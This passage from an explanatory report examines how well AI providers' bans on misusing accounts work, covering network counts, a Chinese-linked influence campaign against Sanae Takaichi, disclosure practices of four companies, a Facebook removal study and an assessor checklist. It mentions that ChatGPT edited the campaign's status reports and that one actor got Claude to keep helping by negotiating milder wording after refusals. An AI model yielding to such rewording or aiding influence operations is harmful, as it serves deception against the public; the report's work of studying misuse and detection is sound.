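A provider could correct for better detection by running the same kinds of staged attack on its system every six months. If these tests showed that it caught 4% of risky accounts in the first half and 10% in the second, it could divide the 80 and 200 accounts in the example by those rates. Both give 2,000, which would show that the number of risky accounts had not changed. The correction is accurate only to the extent that the staged attacks resemble what real attackers do.

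### Why network counts mislead

OpenAI's count of disrupted networks is limited because it includes only those the company found. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks" disrupted since the start of 2024. By October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues had counted over 40 networks since February 2024.

If the two totals are comparable, OpenAI disrupted a little over two networks a month up to October 2024 and fewer than two a month over the following year. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in about the same period, from 200 million to 800 million by OpenAI's figures. The lower rate doesn't show that organised misuse became rarer, because OpenAI may have investigated larger cases, published fewer of them or changed what it counted. Its wording changed from networks it had disrupted in the 2024 total to networks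 it had "disrupted and reported" in the 2025 total.

In October 2026 CoinGape mentioned 30 influence operations that OpenAI had studied since early 2024. This isn't a fall from the earlier total of 40, which also included scams and intrusions. The newer figure is also second-hand, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an updated total for all kinds of network.

When a count rises, an assessor can look for other signs of the cause. If misuse has increased, victims, banks and social media companies should be seeing more of it too. If detection has improved, the provider should be finding operations earlier or uncovering old ones it had missed. If the definition has widened, most of the increase should come from newly included kinds of misuse. More than one of these can happen at once.

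A count of banned "networks" can give equal weight to operations of very different sizes. In two of the seven cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report, the company banned a single ChatGPT account. One account belonged to someone writing about African politics. The other belonged to a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who described a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

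Published cases are a poor basis for identifying trends because providers choose cases that are interesting rather than typical. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the "most notable and novel" it had found.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In the clearest published example of an operation that continued without a provider's help, the provider had refused a request but not yet banned the user. In mid-October 2025, the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister later that month.

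The user proposed a six-part plan that included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every part of the plan except the one about Inner Mongolia.

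OpenAI then looked for traces of the campaign elsewhere. A hashtag from the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", had appeared on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. The accounts that used it also posted cartoons of Takaichi, which OpenAI's models did not appear to have made. Together with the status report, this is strong evidence that the campaign went ahead.

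What replaced ChatGPT is much less clear. The user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that an organisation can run on its own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also claimed that the province had 300 people working on influence operations, and they could have carried out the plan without any model.

The refusal probably did little to hinder the campaign, because the user already had a plan and the work was under way within about two weeks. The campaign's quality may have suffered somewhat, since the first hashtag was in awkward Japanese and a more natural version appeared only in November. A good language model might have caught the mistake, though OpenAI doesn't mention the user asking for help with the hashtag.

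ChatGPT helped the wider influence programme with its paperwork by editing the user's status reports, but press coverage such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) emphasised what ChatGPT refused to do.

The campaign had little effect in any case. By 28 November, none of its videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals may have limited the campaign more than anything OpenAI did. In the formula above, *s* was close to 1, but *h* was small.

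The user still had an account, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. If OpenAI had banned the user in mid-October, it would not have seen the status report and might not have known which hashtag to look for. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left the account open on purpose. After most bans, the provider can no longer see what the user is doing, so a lack of evidence that the misuse moved elsewhere is very weak evidence that it didn't.

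The case may also make bans look weaker than they are. A user can respond to a refusal by rewording the request, but a ban at least prevents this on the banned account. According to Anthropic, when Claude refused to help with parts of an election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, the actor negotiated milder wording and kept building.

Other models aren't perfect substitutes for every actor. The users behind the two campaigns about American technology had Chinese models available, yet they used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI could not determine why, but the users may have wanted better English or been used to ChatGPT. If they chose it for better results, losing access would have made their work somewhat worse.

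### What four companies disclose

The table below compares OpenAI's reports from 2026, Anthropic's report of September 2026 and Google's public reports on misuse of its Gemini models since January 2025. For Microsoft, the table covers the 2024 cases the company investigated with OpenAI and the lawsuit over stolen keys.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | Usually "a cluster" or "a set"; exact when there is only one | Exact in some cases, such as 4 or 29 | Not given in its main reports | Not given for the 2024 cases |
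| Dates | Some requests and posts, seldom the ban | A range for the whole report, with a few dates for single cases | Mostly the period a report covers | Month of discovery in the lawsuit |
| First lead | Sometimes, such as a tip from Meta or WhatsApp | Often, though sometimes only "internal detections" | Rarely | Misuse of customers' keys in the lawsuit |
| Indicators | Screenshots and website names, with technical details in some cases | Domains, network addresses or account names in many cases | Technical details for some malware | Techniques in 2024; further evidence in court filings |
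| Confidence | "Likely" or "very likely", undefined | Low, medium or high in some cases, undefined | Links to groups it already tracks, sometimes with a confidence level | Names groups it already tracks |
| Action taken | Bans, and sharing with partners | Bans, new detection methods, and sharing with partners | Disabled accounts and stronger safeguards | Disabled accounts, a lawsuit and a seized website |
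| Recurrence | Single cases | Single cases, and a few predictions | No rate | The group's reaction, but no rate |

OpenAI's February 2026 report gave a definite number of ChatGPT accounts for only two of its seven cases. Both involved a single account, where an exact count is least useful. For the other five, the report used phrases such as "a small set" or "a number of".

Anthropic gives more numbers and indicators, but not consistently. It reported removing three accounts working for Iranian propaganda institutions but gave no number for the Russian espionage group GTG-20006. It also said it expected the Bangladeshi fake news writer to try to open new accounts and had built methods to detect this. Anthropic could usefully report later whether the writer came back, even if it had found no sign of this.

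Google and Microsoft often rely on their long experience tracking hackers. When they connect misuse of a model to a group that other security companies also follow, readers can compare their description with independent research. OpenAI sometimes does this too, as in *Cyber Operation* (2025), which connects banned accounts to activity that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had reported. These connections help outsiders check who was responsible, but not whether the ban worked.

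Google's January 2025 report found that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. This figure doesn't show whether suspensions work, because it would be the same if Google had banned all of the users or none. It also counts each country once, whether one hacker or a whole department used Gemini.

Microsoft disclosed some details in its lawsuit that threat reports rarely include, such as when it discovered the misuse. A company that sues has to present evidence to a judge, and the defendants can dispute it. Few cases justify the expense, but the filings show that a provider can disclose more without making its detection methods useless.

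### Evidence from account removals on Facebook

Social media companies have been removing accounts for much longer than AI providers have, and researchers have measured some of the effects. A 2023 study in the journal PNAS by Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, two researchers at Meta, examined six occasions when Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. Removing several members of an organisation together is more like a cluster ban than removing one famous person is.

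Thomas and Wahedi studied the audiences of the removed organisations. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. This helps separate the effect of the removals from that of events that affected both groups, such as an election.

On average, the audiences viewed and produced less hateful content after the removals, and interacted less with the rest of the network. The people closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first, but their engagement also fell over time. A provider that checked only in the first week could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

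The results don't apply directly to AI models. Facebook took away the organisations' means of reaching people, whereas a ChatGPT ban takes away a tool and leaves the actor's audience, websites and social media accounts in place. Members of a hate group may also drift away once their leaders are gone, but a scam worker or a government contractor still has a job to do.

Like the providers' reports, the study doesn't show what people did on other services. It measured behaviour on Facebook, and some people may have followed the organisations elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because Meta employed the researchers and held the data.

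An AI provider could count the articles that a fake news network publishes each week before and after a ban, and compare them with the output of similar networks it hasn't yet banned. If output fell only among the banned networks, that would be good evidence that the bans had an effect. The provider shouldn't delay banning a dangerous network for the sake of an experiment, but some comparisons would be possible anyway because some investigations take longer than others.

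### A checklist for an outside assessor

1. Ask for the dates of the first misuse, the first lead and the ban.
2. Find out whether each total counts accounts, people or networks, and whether the definition has changed since the last report.
3. Ask how many investigated cases the provider left out of its public reports, and why.
4. Separate losses that victims or public records confirm from successes that the actor merely claimed.
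5. Ask how long the provider looked for returning actors, and how many it learned about only from others.
6. Check whether the actor's websites and social media accounts stayed active after the ban.
7. Ask which other tools the actor had, and reduce any estimate of harm avoided accordingly.
8. Ask for an error rate from a random audit of bans.
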